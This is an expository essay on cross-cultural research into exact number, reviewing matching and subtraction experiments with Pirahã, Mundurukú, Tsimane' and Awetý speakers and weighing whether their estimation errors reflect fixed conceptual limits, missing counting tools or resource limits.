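# Conceptual limits between minds: what research on number across cultures shows

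## Fixed limits, missing tools and the two non-verbal number systems

Some languages have few words for exact numbers, and at least one appears to have none. Adults who speak these languages answer certain questions about quantity only approximately, and psychologists disagree about why. Without number words, these adults may be unable to think a thought like "exactly seven", or they may only lack a tool, like people who have never encountered writing, and would use it if someone supplied it. The answer also matters outside arithmetic, because some philosophers define a person's good by what she would want if she understood more, which presumes that she could come to understand it, and because people often have to judge work that rests on concepts they don't have.

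In a typical experiment, a researcher drops spools of thread one by one into an opaque cup, and the participant then lays out a line of balloons to match the number of spools. Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, gave this task to nine adults among the Pirahã, a hunter-gatherer people of the Brazilian Amazon, who got 12 of 36 trials exactly right. Their answers had a spread of about 21 percent of the true number, so someone who had watched seven spools go in would usually put down six, seven or eight balloons. Psychologists call the task "nuts-in-a-can", after an earlier version by Gordon (2004), in *Numerical Cognition Without Words*, who put nuts in a can, took them out one at a time and asked after each one whether any were left.

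### Three explanations for a rough answer

A conceptual ceiling is a limit beyond which a mind does not grasp a concept, whatever the cause. At least three causes could produce such a limit in the balloon task, and each leads to a different prediction.

The ceiling could be a fixed limit that no teaching, notation or extra time could remove. Some philosophers argue on general grounds that every mind has such limits, but even if they are right, exact number may not be one of them. A fixed limit would be more likely if learners still failed after years of practice, with a reason to learn and competent lessons in their own language. One adult from the community who learns to count exactly is strong evidence against a limit on adults of that community, whereas a failed course of lessons may only mean that the lessons were bad.

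Or the participants may hit the ceiling because they lack a tool, which could be a word list, a notation or a practice. If so, they should give exact answers once they have the tool, and people who lose the use of it should start making the same errors. *Cross-cultural differences in representations and routines for exact number* (Frank, 2012) reviews a test of the second prediction, in which English speakers who had to repeat a recorded text aloud while they worked fell back on estimation in the hardest matching tasks.

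Under a resource limit, the concept is learnable in principle but requires more time, memory or effort than the learner has. Accuracy should then rise gradually with a longer look or a shorter sequence of events, and fall gradually with a heavier load.

Missing tools and resource limits are hard to tell apart because number words largely serve to save memory. Someone who can say "seven" need not keep seven separate spools in mind. Probably the best way to separate the two is to give people more time and practice but no new symbol or procedure. Errors that shrink under these conditions come from limited resources, while errors that persist until people get a count list or a tally come from a missing tool. The missing tool could also be something other than a word. A participant could have solved the cup task by folding down one finger for each spool, and Frank and colleagues attribute the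 errors to a lack of practice with non-verbal strategies as well as to the lack of words.

### The parts of exact number

Representing a number exactly means representing the size of a set so that adding or removing one item always makes a difference, as "seven" does but "about seven" does not. Izard, Pica and colleagues (2008), in *Exact Equality and Successor Function*, break the idea into parts that a person might acquire at different times.

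One part is exact equality. Two sets are equal in number if each item in one pairs off with exactly one item in the other and nothing is left over. This one-to-one matching needs no counting. If every guest has a chair and every chair has a guest, there are as many chairs as guests. A full grasp of equality also includes knowing that adding or removing one item always changes the number, while exchanging an item for a different one does not.

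The whole numbers also form an unending sequence, because adding one to any number gives the next. Mathematicians call this rule the successor function. Frege and Russell defined the whole numbers through matching, while Peano derived them from the successor function. Both approaches produce the same numbers.

Children can use matching to keep track of a set without knowing in general which events change its number. Izard and colleagues describe a game for children of about three, played with finger puppets and a toy tree that has six branches. Five or six puppets sat on the branches and then went into a box. The experimenter helped the child put five back and watched whether the child searched the box for another. Children searched more often when there had been six, so they were using the branches to keep track of an exact set. But if the experimenter had added a puppet to the box, removed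 one, or swapped one for another before the puppets went back on the tree, the children's searching fell to chance. With sets of two or three, they handled additions and removals correctly.

Children come to understand even later that the number sequence never ends. In their review *Ontogenetic Origins of Human Integer Representations*, Carey and Barner (2019) put this at around five and a half, a year or two after children learn to count out sets correctly.

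Izard and colleagues found a similar split among adult Mundurucú, an Amazonian people whose language has words for about one to five and none for larger exact numbers. Mundurucú speakers did better than chance at judging the effect of adding, removing or swapping a single hidden item. Some who spoke only Mundurucú could also recite the Portuguese number words, but they guessed which of two such words meant more if either was above five. The researchers infer that their grasp of the successor function is at best limited. The guessing is weaker evidence for this than it looks, since people can fail to order foreign words and still understand that one can always add one more.

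### Words, concepts and success at a task

Having a number word, having the concept and passing a test can each occur without the others, and much of the dispute in this field comes from confusing the three.

Small children learn number words before they have the concepts. Carey and Barner report that middle-class American children can recite the numbers to about ten soon after they turn two, but a child at this stage who is asked for two fish just hands over some fish. The child learns what "one" means, then months later "two", then "three", and can reliably count out larger sets only at three and a half or four.

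Concepts, or at least parts of them, can exist without words. Pirahã has no word even for "one", yet the Pirahã adults who struggled with the cup task matched a visible row of spools correctly in 54 of 56 trials. As Frank and colleagues point out, a person can complete the row by following the rule "put one balloon next to one spool" and never represent the total. So the participants understood that one balloon too many is a mistake, but they may not have had a total such as seven in mind.

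Failure can also mislead. The Mundurucú found it very hard to judge hidden items from a computer animation in which puzzle pieces disappeared into a can. But Izard and colleagues had included trials with only a few pieces, and trials where the change involved five pieces instead of one, and people did no better on those. Their difficulty was in following a chain of events for 20 seconds, which is clearly a resource limit. Without those comparison trials, the low scores would have looked like trouble with exactness.

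Frank distinguishes between a representation of number (a set of symbols, such as a count list or the beads of an abacus) and a routine (a procedure that uses the symbols, such as counting or column addition). To store and manipulate an exact quantity, a person needs to have both available when doing the task.

### What people can do without counting

Before anyone teaches them anything, humans have two ways of taking in quantity, and they share both with other animals.

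Small-set tracking represents up to three or four individual items exactly. The mind opens one slot in working memory for each object and follows the objects in parallel. It represents three objects by using three slots, without a symbol for the number three. In experiments that Carey and Barner describe, infants see toys go into a box and then reach in for them. With one, two or three toys, they keep searching until they have them all. With four or more, their performance drops sharply.

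The approximate number system estimates the size of larger sets, with an error that grows in proportion to the number of things. How easily people can tell two sets apart therefore depends on the ratio between them. Eight sticks are easy to tell from sixteen, but telling fifteen from sixteen is close to guesswork. Cheyette (2021), in *Making Sense of Number, Bit-by-Bit*, traces the first measurements to the economist William Stanley Jevons, who in 1871 threw black beans towards a small box 1,027 times and guessed at a glance how many had landed inside. He was never wrong about three or four beans, but beyond that his average error rose by about 0.12 of a bean for each additional bean.

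Neither system contains exact number. Small-set tracking has only a few slots. The approximate system has no such limit, but it works in continuous magnitudes, like lengths. As Izard and colleagues explain, two such magnitudes can at most be close enough to pass as equal, and none is the next one after another.

Researchers disagree about where the concept of exact number comes from, and their theories make different predictions about adults who have no count list. Some psychologists hold that children are born with a system for exact number. If so, these adults have the concept and lack only the words for it. Carey thinks children first learn the count list as a meaningless string, then work out from its order that each word means one more than the last. If she is right, people who have never met a count list, verbal or otherwise, should not develop the full concept. A third theory holds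 that the concept develops from one-to-one matching and does not require language.

### How exact an estimate can be

In the usual model of the approximate system, a person who sees n items makes an estimate drawn at random from a bell curve centred on n, with a standard deviation of w times n. The constant w is the Weber fraction, the size of the error relative to the number, and a smaller w means finer discrimination. Gordon found that this ratio was about 0.15 in Pirahã adults' answers for sets above three, roughly the same as for American college students when they estimate.

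People answer in whole numbers, so the estimate has to be rounded. Van Tiel, Sauerland and Franke (2022) do this in *Meaning and Use in the Expression of Estimative Probability* by taking the area under the bell curve within half a unit of each whole number. For five items and w = 0.15, the standard deviation is 0.75. The answer is correct when the estimate falls between 4.5 and 5.5, within two thirds of a standard deviation of the centre, which happens about half the time. For ten items, the standard deviation doubles to 1.5 but the target is still one unit wide, so the chance drops to about a quarter. In general, the chance of a correct answer for n items is 2Φ(1/(2wn)) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

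| Items shown (w = 0.15) | Standard deviation | Exactly right | Right to within one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.45 | 73% | over 99% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 50% | 95% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 26% | 68% |
| 20 | 3.0 | 13% | 38% |

So a person who only estimates will still be exactly right fairly often, and a few correct answers do not show that anyone counted. With the cup task's larger spread of 0.21, the model predicts that an estimator will be exactly right about seven items roughly 27 percent of the time. That is not far from the third of trials that the Pirahã participants got right across all set sizes.

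Conclusions should not depend heavily on a particular value of w, because estimates vary widely. In *Comparing Numerical Comparison Tasks*, Guillaume and Van Rinsveld (2018) compared more than 68 experiments and found average values for young adults from under 0.10 to over 0.60. van Tiel and colleagues measured 0.35 in people who judged the share of red marbles in a vase. At that value, people would get even a set of five exactly right only 22 percent of the time. But whatever the value of w, errors widen steadily as sets grow.

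The row for three items shows why most psychologists believe in a separate system for small sets. Estimation with w = 0.15 would get three wrong about a quarter of the time, but people almost never do. A lower w could also explain this accuracy, so Revkin and colleagues in 2008 compared sets of one to eight with sets of ten to eighty in steps of ten, which have the same ratios. Cheyette recounts that people were nearly perfect from one to four but not from ten to forty. *Topographic numerosity maps cover subitizing and estimation ranges* acknowledges that not everyone accepts the division into two systems, and Cheyette argues that a single mechanism with a limited capacity for information would produce both patterns. On either account, the ceiling for exactness without counting is around four.

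### Why psychologists went to the Amazon

Almost every adult in an industrial society learned to count as a child, so they cannot show how an adult mind handles quantity if it has never had number words. Infants and animals have no number words either, but they also lack much else that adults have. Gordon studied the Pirahã to ask whether there are concepts that people cannot entertain because of the language they speak. Number suits this question because the right answers are clear and languages differ widely in their number words. Frank adds that many of the most informative languages, in Amazonia and Melanesia, are disappearing.

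These experiments measure what people do with the tools and practices of their community, not the general ability of a people. Caleb Everett (2021), in *The diversity of linguistic references to quantities across the world's cultures*, uses the word "numbers" only for verbal symbols of precise quantities, which people have to create and pass on. He distinguishes them from the coarse sense of quantity that everyone is born with. That inborn sense is intact wherever researchers have tested it. Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004), in *Exact and approximate arithmetic in an Amazonian indigene group*, found that the Mundurucú can compare and add approximate quantities far larger than any they can name, although they fail at exact arithmetic beyond four or five.

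Researchers can also easily misjudge which number tools a language has. The only published description of counting in Awetý, another language of the Brazilian Amazon, reported five or ten number terms, with those above five unstable. da Silva Sinha, Kamaiura Sabino and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, found a shared system of exactly twenty terms. They then gave twelve Awetý speakers and twelve speakers of Brazilian Portuguese the same non-verbal tasks with quantities up to twenty, and the two groups did about equally well. Someone relying on the older description would have predicted failures above ten, or even above five, that did not occur.

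## Experiments with speakers of languages that have few or no number words

The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf argued that the language people speak shapes how they think. In most modern versions of his idea, having words for some things only makes people notice or remember them more readily. Gordon went to the Pirahã to test the strongest version, that a language can prevent its speakers from entertaining a concept at all. Technical terms are unsuitable for this test because someone who has never heard of quarks can still speak perfect English and can learn about quarks in English. Number words, by contrast, belong to the basic vocabulary of most languages, and Pirahã seemed to have only three words for quantity, meaning "one", "two" and "many".

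### Gordon's eight tasks

Gordon began with informal sessions, helped by Daniel and Keren Everett, two linguists who had worked with the Pirahã for more than 20 years. He wanted to know whether people combined their few number words to express larger numbers, or used their fingers instead. They never combined the words, and when they used their fingers, they did not hold up one per object. A man who seemed to be in his fifties held up five fingers and then three for a set of four objects, and he held up five for a set of ten.

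On a second visit, which lasted two months, Gordon tested one woman and all six men from two villages. Four of the men supplied most of the data. In the matching tasks, he laid out objects on his side of a stick, and the participant tried to "make it the same" on the other side with a row of batteries.

| Task | What the participant had to do | Accuracy as the sets grew |
|---|---|---|
| Line match | Match a row of batteries | About 75% up to the largest sets |
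| Cluster match | Match a cluster of nuts | Good up to two or three, then falling to zero |
| Right-angle match | Match a row that pointed away from the participant | Good up to two or three, then falling to zero |
| Uneven match | Match a row with irregular gaps | Falling up to six, then nearly perfect from seven to ten |
| Line drawing | Copy a row of drawn lines on paper | Among the worst of all |
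| Brief view | Match a set seen for one second | Falling steadily from three |
| Nuts in a can | Say after each removal whether any nuts were left | Falling from the very smallest sets |
| Candy in a box | Pick the box with the right number of fish on its lid | Rarely above chance, even for three against four |

The drawing task probably provides little evidence about number, because the Pirahã don't draw and the participants sighed and groaned over each straight line. In the other matching tasks, the average answer was almost exactly correct, but the spread of answers grew with the number being matched, which is how the approximate number system behaves. Gordon took the accurate averages as a sign that people understood the tasks and were trying hard. He concluded that people without a number system cannot represent even four or five exactly, and called the Pirahã "a rare and perhaps unique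 case for strong linguistic determinism".

Two results in the table fit this conclusion badly. Someone who only estimates, with a Weber fraction of 0.15, will be exactly right about ten objects roughly a quarter of the time, yet Gordon's participants still matched plain rows correctly about three times in four. That looks more like pairing items one by one and sometimes making a mistake. The near-perfect scores on long uneven rows are even harder to explain by estimation. Gordon suggests that the gaps broke the row into groups of two or three, and that people copied it group by group. If so, they could reproduce ten objects exactly without a word for ten, at least when the layout suggested a way to do it.

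### Naming spools upwards and downwards

Daniel Everett came to doubt that Pirahã had any number words, and he joined Frank and colleagues to check. They showed each of six speakers one spool of thread, asked how much or how many it was, and then added spools one at a time up to ten. All six called one spool *hói*. They used *hoí* for two or more and *baágiso* for three or more, which roughly fits the meanings "one", "about two" and "many".

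The researchers then reversed the task with four speakers, starting with ten spools and taking them away. People used *hói* for as many as six spools, *hoí* for four to ten and *baágiso* for seven to ten. Everyone was saying *hói* by the time four spools were left, according to *The relationship between culture and cognition / language*, a web page from the MIT laboratory of Edward Gibson, who led the expedition with Frank. A word like "few" would stretch to six spools when the pile used to be bigger, but a word for "one", or even for "roughly one", should not. The researchers therefore translate the three words as "few", "some" and "many", and conclude that the language has no way to express an exact quantity.

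Gordon gave a different explanation in Science News' *Numbers beyond words*. He compared the Pirahã words to the English "a couple of", which usually means two but can mean a few more. When the quantities increase, a speaker has just used the word for one, so the next word naturally means two. When they decrease, the words come in the reverse order, and Gordon thinks this confused people.

*How Numerical Bootstrapping Fails* (Bisbee, Tang and colleagues, 2020), a later study from his own laboratory, provides some evidence on this point. It ran both versions with 56 American children aged two to four, many of whom knew the exact meaning of only a few number words or none. The children used number words loosely, but their answers did not shift with the direction of the count as the Pirahã answers had. Loosely used number words evidently need not behave like *hói*, which favours translating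 *hói* as "few". But the comparison is imperfect, because the children had a memorised count list to rely on and about two thirds of them counted out each set.

Four speakers are weak evidence for a claim about a whole language, but several linguists who worked with the Pirahã over more than 50 years also reported no other number words. Researchers have classified other languages as "one, two, many" after asking only about growing sets, and Frank suspects that some of these languages also lack number words. *Numeral Systems Across Languages Support Efficient Communication*, a comparison of number vocabularies, keeps Gordon's translation because so few researchers have tested other languages with shrinking sets. Pirahã may look unique partly because most of the other candidates haven't been tested this way.

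### Matching with a demonstration first

Frank and colleagues also repeated Gordon's matching tasks in a third village, with seven men and seven women, who made up most of its adults. They gave more careful instructions. Gibson laid out two spools, and Frank, playing the participant, put a balloon in front of each. They did the same with three spools. The participant then practiced with both set sizes, and the researchers corrected any mistakes. The test followed, with sets of up to ten.

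Participants made almost no errors with a plain row of spools. The published article reports two wrong trials out of 56, both by the same person, while MIT reports four wrong trials across 17 participants. MIT students made about as many mistakes on similar tasks because they hurried and left out an item. Participants did nearly as well when the gaps in the row were irregular, getting 50 of 56 trials right.

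Scores fell sharply when participants could no longer place the balloons opposite the spools. If the row of spools pointed away from the participant, or if the experimenter hid it behind a folder, only 24 of 56 answers were correct. The cup task described earlier was about as hard. A photograph from the right-angle task shows a participant who laid nine balloons next to a row of ten spools.

The low score at right angles is the more surprising one, because all the spools stayed in view and participants could have touched one for each balloon they put down. If they had simply lacked memory, they should have done better here than when the spools were out of sight, but they did not. With so few trials this is only a hint, but it suggests that participants were limited more by the lack of a procedure for keeping their place than by memory.

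These results led Frank and colleagues to a weaker conclusion about language than Gordon's. They argue that people can understand that a match must be exact without having number words, but need number words or some practised substitute to keep track of an exact quantity across time and space. They call number words a "cognitive technology" and compare them to alphabetic writing.

### A third study and two explanations

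Caleb Everett, Daniel and Keren's son, had spent part of his childhood among the Pirahã. He and his mother, by then Keren Madora, tried to settle the disagreement by running experiments with 14 adults whom neither team had tested, using the same spools and balloons as Frank's team. They published the results in 2012, and Caleb Everett's *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition* (2013) presents them alongside the earlier ones.

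| Task | Frank and colleagues | Everett and Madora | Expected from estimation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain row | 54 of 56 | 32 of 56 | about 23 of 56 |
| Row at right angles | 24 of 56 | 24 of 56 | about 23 of 56 |
| Hidden row | 24 of 56 | 24 of 56 | about 23 of 56 |

The last column applies the bell-curve model with a Weber fraction of 0.15. It assumes that each person did one trial with four spools and three with larger sets of up to ten, as the MIT account of the procedure implies. The model predicts the scores on the two harder tasks almost perfectly in both studies. The studies therefore agree on those tasks that people estimated when they could not pair the objects directly.

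The studies got different results with the plain row. Everett and Madora's participants got 57 percent of these trials right, a much lower share than in Frank's village. Everett interprets their answers as estimates because the spread was again about 0.15 of the set size. But 32 is noticeably more than 23, so some people may have paired off items some of the time.

Everett thinks earlier teaching explains the difference. Frank's team had worked in Xagiopai, the only Pirahã village with a large government presence, and Madora had lived there in the early 2000s. The team did not know that she had tried to teach the villagers to count, using invented Pirahã number words and exercises much like the experimental tasks. Madora recalls that people who learned the words did better at the exercises. Everett, who points out in *Language and Numbers* that Madora is his mother, admits that he cannot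 be certain the lessons made the difference.

Gibson's laboratory blames the instructions. It argues that people in the other villages thought a roughly equal row was good enough, and gave the experimenters what they seemed to want. The lab writes on its web page that Gordon lacked a good translator, and that in one of his videos someone can be heard telling a participant "he wants you to do it faster". Everett replies that the other studies did have a fluent translator. He adds that confused people would have answered erratically, whereas the errors grew with the size of the set.

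This reply shows that the participants had some idea what to do, but they may have thought they were supposed to estimate, in which case their errors would grow in exactly the same way. The accurate averages that reassured Gordon don't rule this out either.

Participants in these experiments may misunderstand the task. In 2007, Gibson's team asked four Pirahã adults to choose between a pile of five candies and a pile of six. All four asked what other goods the visitors had, and then why they could not have all the candy. Each finally took the nearer pile. Everett later tried tasks built on familiar actions, asking ten people to repeat a number of stomps or paddle strokes. After two stomps, people stomped 3.75 times on average. Small-set tracking should make two easy to match, so they were probably copying a rhythmic performance rather than a number. Everett says the paddling answers for sets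 above two were wrong often enough to suggest that people had not understood the task.

The instructions account also has a problem, because Everett and Madora copied the method of Frank's team, who believe that a demonstration was enough to make the task clear. It is odd that the same procedure should work in one village and fail in another. Anyone who credits the lessons must explain why they helped only with plain rows. Nobody in Xagiopai used an invented number word in the naming task, and the villagers' scores at right angles and with hidden rows were identical to those of people who had had no lessons. Frank thinks a middle position is possible, in which exposure to the lessons helped people construct a matching strategy even though they never adopted the words. This seems the most plausible reading, but only a new test in an untaught village, with a separate check of what people think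 they should do, could confirm it.

Both explanations make a fixed limit on exact matching unlikely. If the instructions caused the errors, the adults in the other villages may have been able to match exactly all along. If the lessons made the difference, then adults who never learned to count still learned an exact procedure from a teacher, as one would expect if they had only lacked a tool.

### Matching by rule

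People can complete the plain row by following a rule, so success at it may not show that they are thinking about number. Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist at Harvard, raised this objection in Science News, suggesting that the Pirahã may simply have matched each spool with a balloon.

The puppet experiments with young children show that this is possible. Spelke (2017), in *Core Knowledge, Language, and Number*, reports that the children no longer noticed a missing sixth puppet when the tree had eleven branches instead of six, so they had been relying on the pairing of puppets with branches. With six branches, they searched correctly if one puppet left the box and came back, but not if an identical-looking puppet replaced it, although the number was the same in both cases. The children seem to have had a particular group of individuals in mind, and Spelke concludes that they had no notion of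 exact equality between different sets.

Pirahã adults differ from three-year-olds, and Frank's team accept the objection only as it applies to totals. Participants had seen the task demonstrated with only two and three spools, where exact and approximate matching give nearly the same result. When the sets grew to eight or ten, almost everyone still placed exactly one balloon per spool. Frank argues that people could have generalised in this way only if they already had the idea of an exact match.

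This argument supports one part of exact number, that a match fails if a single item is left over, but it gives no evidence that the Pirahã know which events change the number of a set they can't see. A test of that would resemble the earlier one with the Mundurukú, who judged the effect of adding, removing or swapping a hidden item. Frank said in 2008 that he planned to test whether the Pirahã notice such additions and removals.

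The philosophers Laurence and Margolis, in *Linguistic Determinism and the Innate Basis of Number*, hold that humans are born with at least some precise representations of number and deny that the cross-cultural studies show otherwise. Spelke's point is a reason not to use the plain-row result as evidence for this view, but Gordon's errors do not refute it, since people can have a concept and still lack the means to apply it to a hidden row.

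### Subtraction among the Mundurukú

About 7,000 people speak Mundurukú, which made possible a larger and better controlled study than any with the Pirahã. For *Exact and approximate arithmetic in an Amazonian indigene group*, the linguist Pierre Pica carried a solar-powered laptop through several villages in 2003 and tested 55 adults and children. Ten French speakers did the same tasks. Pica and his colleagues divided the Mundurukú participants into six groups by age, schooling and knowledge of Portuguese.

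The researchers first showed people between one and 15 dots in random order and asked how many there were. Only the words for one and two had exact meanings. People used the word for five, literally "one hand" or "a handful", in only 28 percent of the trials with five dots, and they also used it for six, seven, eight or nine. They had no settled vocabulary for numbers above five. One answer for 13 dots was "all the fingers of the hands and then some more". Some people could match dots to their fingers and toes when asked to count, but they did so slowly and rarely by choice.

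The Mundurukú did well with large approximate quantities. In one task, they saw two clouds of 20 to 80 dots and had to point to the one with more dots. Even the youngest group chose correctly in 70.5 percent of trials, where guessing would give 50 percent, and everyone did better as the ratio between the clouds grew. The Mundurukú's Weber fraction was 0.17, against 0.12 for the French speakers. In another task, participants saw two sets of dots drop into a can one after the other, then judged whether the total was more or less than a third set. The Mundurukú were as accurate as the French speakers on this task.

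Exact subtraction gave a very different result. People watched dots go into the can and some come out, as in six minus four, then pointed to one of three pictures to show whether zero, one or two dots were left. Mundurukú speakers were nearly always right when the can had held fewer than four dots at the start. From four dots on, their scores dropped with every increase in the starting number. With eight dots they were right in 49.6 percent of trials, compared with the 33.3 percent expected from guessing. The starting number barely affected the French speakers' scores.

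Someone who only estimated would score about the same. Suppose her estimates have a standard deviation of 0.17 times the number of dots, which is about 1.4 for eight dots and 1.2 for seven. When she subtracts one estimate from the other, their errors combine to give the difference a standard deviation of √(1.4² + 1.2²), or about 1.8. The true answer is one, but her estimate will often be closer to zero or two. If the three answers are equally common, under this model she would choose correctly about 48 percent of the time with eight dots. Pica's team fitted an equation of this kind to all the scores for one to eight dots.

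The subtraction task avoids two problems with the Pirahã studies. High scores on small sets show that people understood the task. And because every answer was two or less, nobody failed because they lacked a word for the answer or a way to give it. People had trouble keeping track of the larger starting numbers. This is good evidence that the Mundurukú were estimating in a task that calls for exact number, though it doesn't show whether they could have learned to work with exact numbers instead.

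The naming results also show that a word like "five" does not make a number exact by itself. Pica and colleagues suggest that the Mundurukú lack a counting routine, in which the speaker matches each number word to exactly one object and the last word gives the total. If so, the lack of this routine, rather than of vocabulary, would explain why their number words are inexact.

Later fieldwork revealed an exact procedure within the Mundurucu language. Pica and Lecomte (2008), in *Theoretical Implications of the Study of Numbers and Numerals in Mundurucu*, describe what they call parallel numbers. The ordinary word for two is *xep-xep*, and a further repetition, *xep-xep-xep*, means "two on both sides". Speakers use such forms for things with a natural symmetry, such as fingers or poles. "Three on both sides" means one set of three opposite another, so that the size of each can be checked against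 the other. It does not mean six. Pica and Lecomte regard this as a form of one-to-one matching. Only experts use these expressions, mostly in game-like activities, but the expressions suggest that people can recognise an exact match and even build it into their grammar without developing a number system.

### Words, schooling and daily life

Pirahã hunters differ from French or American adults in many ways besides having few or no number words. The Pirahã in these studies had no schooling in arithmetic, traded without money and rarely if ever needed to know whether there were seven or eight of anything. Any of these differences could explain why they estimated quantities. Frank distinguishes two possibilities. People might use number words as part of their procedures for keeping track of quantities. Or a society that needs exact quantities might develop both number words and other habits,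 such as tallying and grouping, and people might keep track of quantities mainly through those habits.

Caleb Everett, who believes number words matter, accepts that culture may come first. The Pirahã have shown little interest in borrowing number words, just as they decline most of the tools outsiders offer. He expects they would excel at all these tasks if they grew up with the words.

Comparing groups within one people removes some of the differences that complicate comparisons between peoples. Among the Mundurukú, neither schooling nor speaking Portuguese measurably affected how well people compared clouds of dots. The more bilingual and educated group did slightly better at exact subtraction, but mainly with fewer than five dots, so a little schooling evidently had not taught them the missing routine. Schooling can also affect how people cope with the test itself. Gibson's laboratory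 found that Tsimane' adults in Bolivia with less than three years of school judged dots worse on a computer than on printed cards, while those with more schooling did equally well on both. The small gap between the Mundurukú and French Weber fractions might therefore be due more to testing on a laptop than to a difference in how well the two groups judge number.

The Awetý also live mainly by fishing and small-scale farming, barter for goods and have little formal mathematics teaching. Yet the twelve speakers whom da Silva Sinha and colleagues tested correctly matched scattered sets of up to twenty blocks in about 95 percent of trials. When they had to listen to a series of knocks and lay out one block for each, they were right 87.5 percent of the time. So this way of life does not by itself limit people to estimating. Besides their twenty number words, the Awetý have a practised routine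 of counting on fingers and toes, and some had attended local schools. The comparison suggests that exact matching depends more on counting tools in general than on number words in particular.

Evidence from Australia suggests that other strategies can sometimes replace number words. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* reports that children in the Northern Territory who spoke Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa, languages without words for high exact numbers, did as well on exact number tasks as English-speaking children in Melbourne. The Melbourne children relied on language, while the Northern Territory children used spatial strategies, such as remembering where each object had been. The Northern Territory children may have encountered numbers in other ways, and a strategy based on position would not have helped with spools dropped into a cup. But the result is hard to reconcile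 with the idea that anyone without number words must estimate.

These studies provide their strongest evidence when participants succeed. If adults whose language has no number words can match ten spools exactly, the task does not require a word for ten. Failures are much harder to interpret because the participants differ from the comparison group in so many ways. Failures also cannot show that a limit is fixed, because the experimenters tested people only with the tools they already had.

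## Studies that separate language from culture

*Counting Ability May Emerge From the “Cognitive Technology” of Number Words* (Association for Psychological Science) points out that it is hard to tell whether the Pirahã estimate because they lack number words or because their culture puts less emphasis on exact numbers. Young (2022), in *We’re only able to mentally represent an exact number*, notes that some researchers prefer the second explanation, which they call indifference. If they are right, the errors in the cup task don't show a conceptual limit.

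Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by comparing people who share a culture but know different amounts of number language, and by preventing people who have used number words all their lives from saying them to themselves for a few minutes. If number words matter in themselves, people should be less exact without them. If a community's way of life matters more, its members should do about equally well however much they know about counting, and people who briefly can't use number words should be as exact as before.

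### Tsimane' adults with long and short counts

The Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, have a decimal number system in which eleven is "ten-one" and twelve is "ten-two". The system continues well past 40, but many adults have learned only the beginning. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022), in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, tested 30 adults. Half could count past 40, and the other half stopped between 6 and 20, whether they counted in Tsimane' or in Spanish.

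The researchers laid out a line of white pebbles, and participants made a line with the same number of glass pebbles. In the easier version the two lines ran parallel, so participants could put each glass pebble next to a white one. In the harder version the lines ran at right angles, as in one of the Pirahã tasks. High counters began with ten pebbles, and low counters with two fewer than their highest count. After each correct answer the next line had two more pebbles, and after each mistake it had one fewer.

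High counters made no mistakes with parallel lines, but low counters got only 70 percent right when there were more than five pebbles. Estimating with a Weber fraction of 0.15 would give about 40 percent correct for six pebbles and 20 percent for twelve, so the low counters were doing more than estimating, but they would have scored higher if they had always paired off the pebbles. Their result falls between the two conflicting Pirahã results for a plain row. Yet the low counters knew at least six number words and lived among others who could count much further, so mistakes with a plain row can evidently occur in a community that has a full number system.

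### Finding the point where exactness ends

Pitt and his co-authors wanted to find the number at which each person stopped being exact when the lines ran at right angles. The largest set a person matched would be a poor measure, because people who estimate are sometimes right by luck. The number of pebbles at which the task settled would also be a poor measure. Adding two pebbles after a success and removing one after a failure makes the number settle where people succeed a third of the time, since each gain of two then cancels two losses of one. With a Weber fraction of 0.15, someone who only estimated would reach that point at seven or eight pebbles.

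The researchers therefore fitted a model to each person's answers. In outline, they assumed that a person reproduces sets exactly up to some number, the switch point, and estimates beyond it. They then found the switch point that best explained all of that person's right and wrong answers.

Suppose a woman can count to eight. She starts with six pebbles, gets six and eight right, misses ten and nine, and then gets eight right again. If she were estimating throughout, she would get all three of the correct answers only about 4 percent of the time, while someone who represents sets of up to eight exactly would almost always get them. Her misses at nine and ten count against a higher switch point, so the best guess for the switch point is eight. A single correct answer at twelve would hardly change this, because an estimator gets twelve right about one time in five.

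Young reports that the switch points averaged 28 for high counters and 7 for low counters, and that no low counter's switch point was above 11. With one exception, everyone's switch point was at or below the highest number they could count to. Pitt and colleagues conclude that language enables the concepts of large exact numbers, and call their evidence unambiguous.

The evidence is good, but weaker than it first appears. The average of 28 is probably an extrapolation. In Young's account, a session ended once someone had matched three sets of 20 or more, so few people can have seen as many as 28 pebbles. The low counters' average is close to that expected from someone who only estimates, so the result depends heavily on the model's ability to distinguish low counters from pure estimators. People who can count to 20 are a weak test of the upper limit, since they would stay below it even if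 they estimated from the start. The people with the shortest counts provide the real test. If matching had nothing to do with counting, someone who stops counting at six or eight could have matched twelve pebbles, but only one person broke the pattern.

Many people switched well below their highest count, which makes sense if reciting a number word is easier than using it. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* describes the same gap in another Amazonian sample, whose members could almost always recite to a higher number than they could count out in objects on request.

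The study also can't rule out a third factor that makes people both better counters and more exact. Schooling is the obvious candidate, but da Silva Sinha and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis in which more than half of Tsimane' adults without any schooling could count fully, perhaps because they had taken part in a market economy. Trade is therefore another possible factor, since a man who sells rice by the sack learns both the number words and that it matters if one sack is missing. Indifference to exact number is a less convincing explanation here than in the Pirahã studies, because we wouldn't expect an indifferent person to be exact up to seven or eight and then stop.

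### Tsimane' children who understand equality before they can count

Someone can fail to reproduce a line of twelve pebbles and still know that twelve and thirteen are different. To test whether this knowledge depends on counting, researchers need children who differ in counting ability but in little else. In industrial societies, nearly all children learn to count at about the same age, so their counting improves together with their memory, attention and schooling. Tsimane' children learn to count later and at very different ages.

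*Mastery of the logic of natural numbers* (Jara-Ettinger et al., 2017) used this variation to compare children's counting with their understanding of exact equality. The two were related even after accounting for age and education, but some children had mastered counting without understanding exact equality, and the reverse was true of others.

Some children understand exact equality before they can count, and others can count without understanding it, so neither skill seems strictly necessary for the other. Some of these cases may be measurement errors, since a child can guess well or lose interest halfway through a test. But such errors would have to explain both groups, and the researchers conclude that counting and number concepts are at least partly separate achievements.

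Pitt, Schneider and colleagues, in *Procedures and principles of number*, also found Tsimane' participants who could count out sets correctly but did badly on questions about the principles behind counting, such as whether a later number word always means a larger number. How high people could count predicted their scores, but age and schooling did not reliably predict them. The researchers infer that people learn about number piece by piece, as a set of procedures, whatever their age. This fits poorly with the theory that learning to count involves a sudden insight into how all the number words work.

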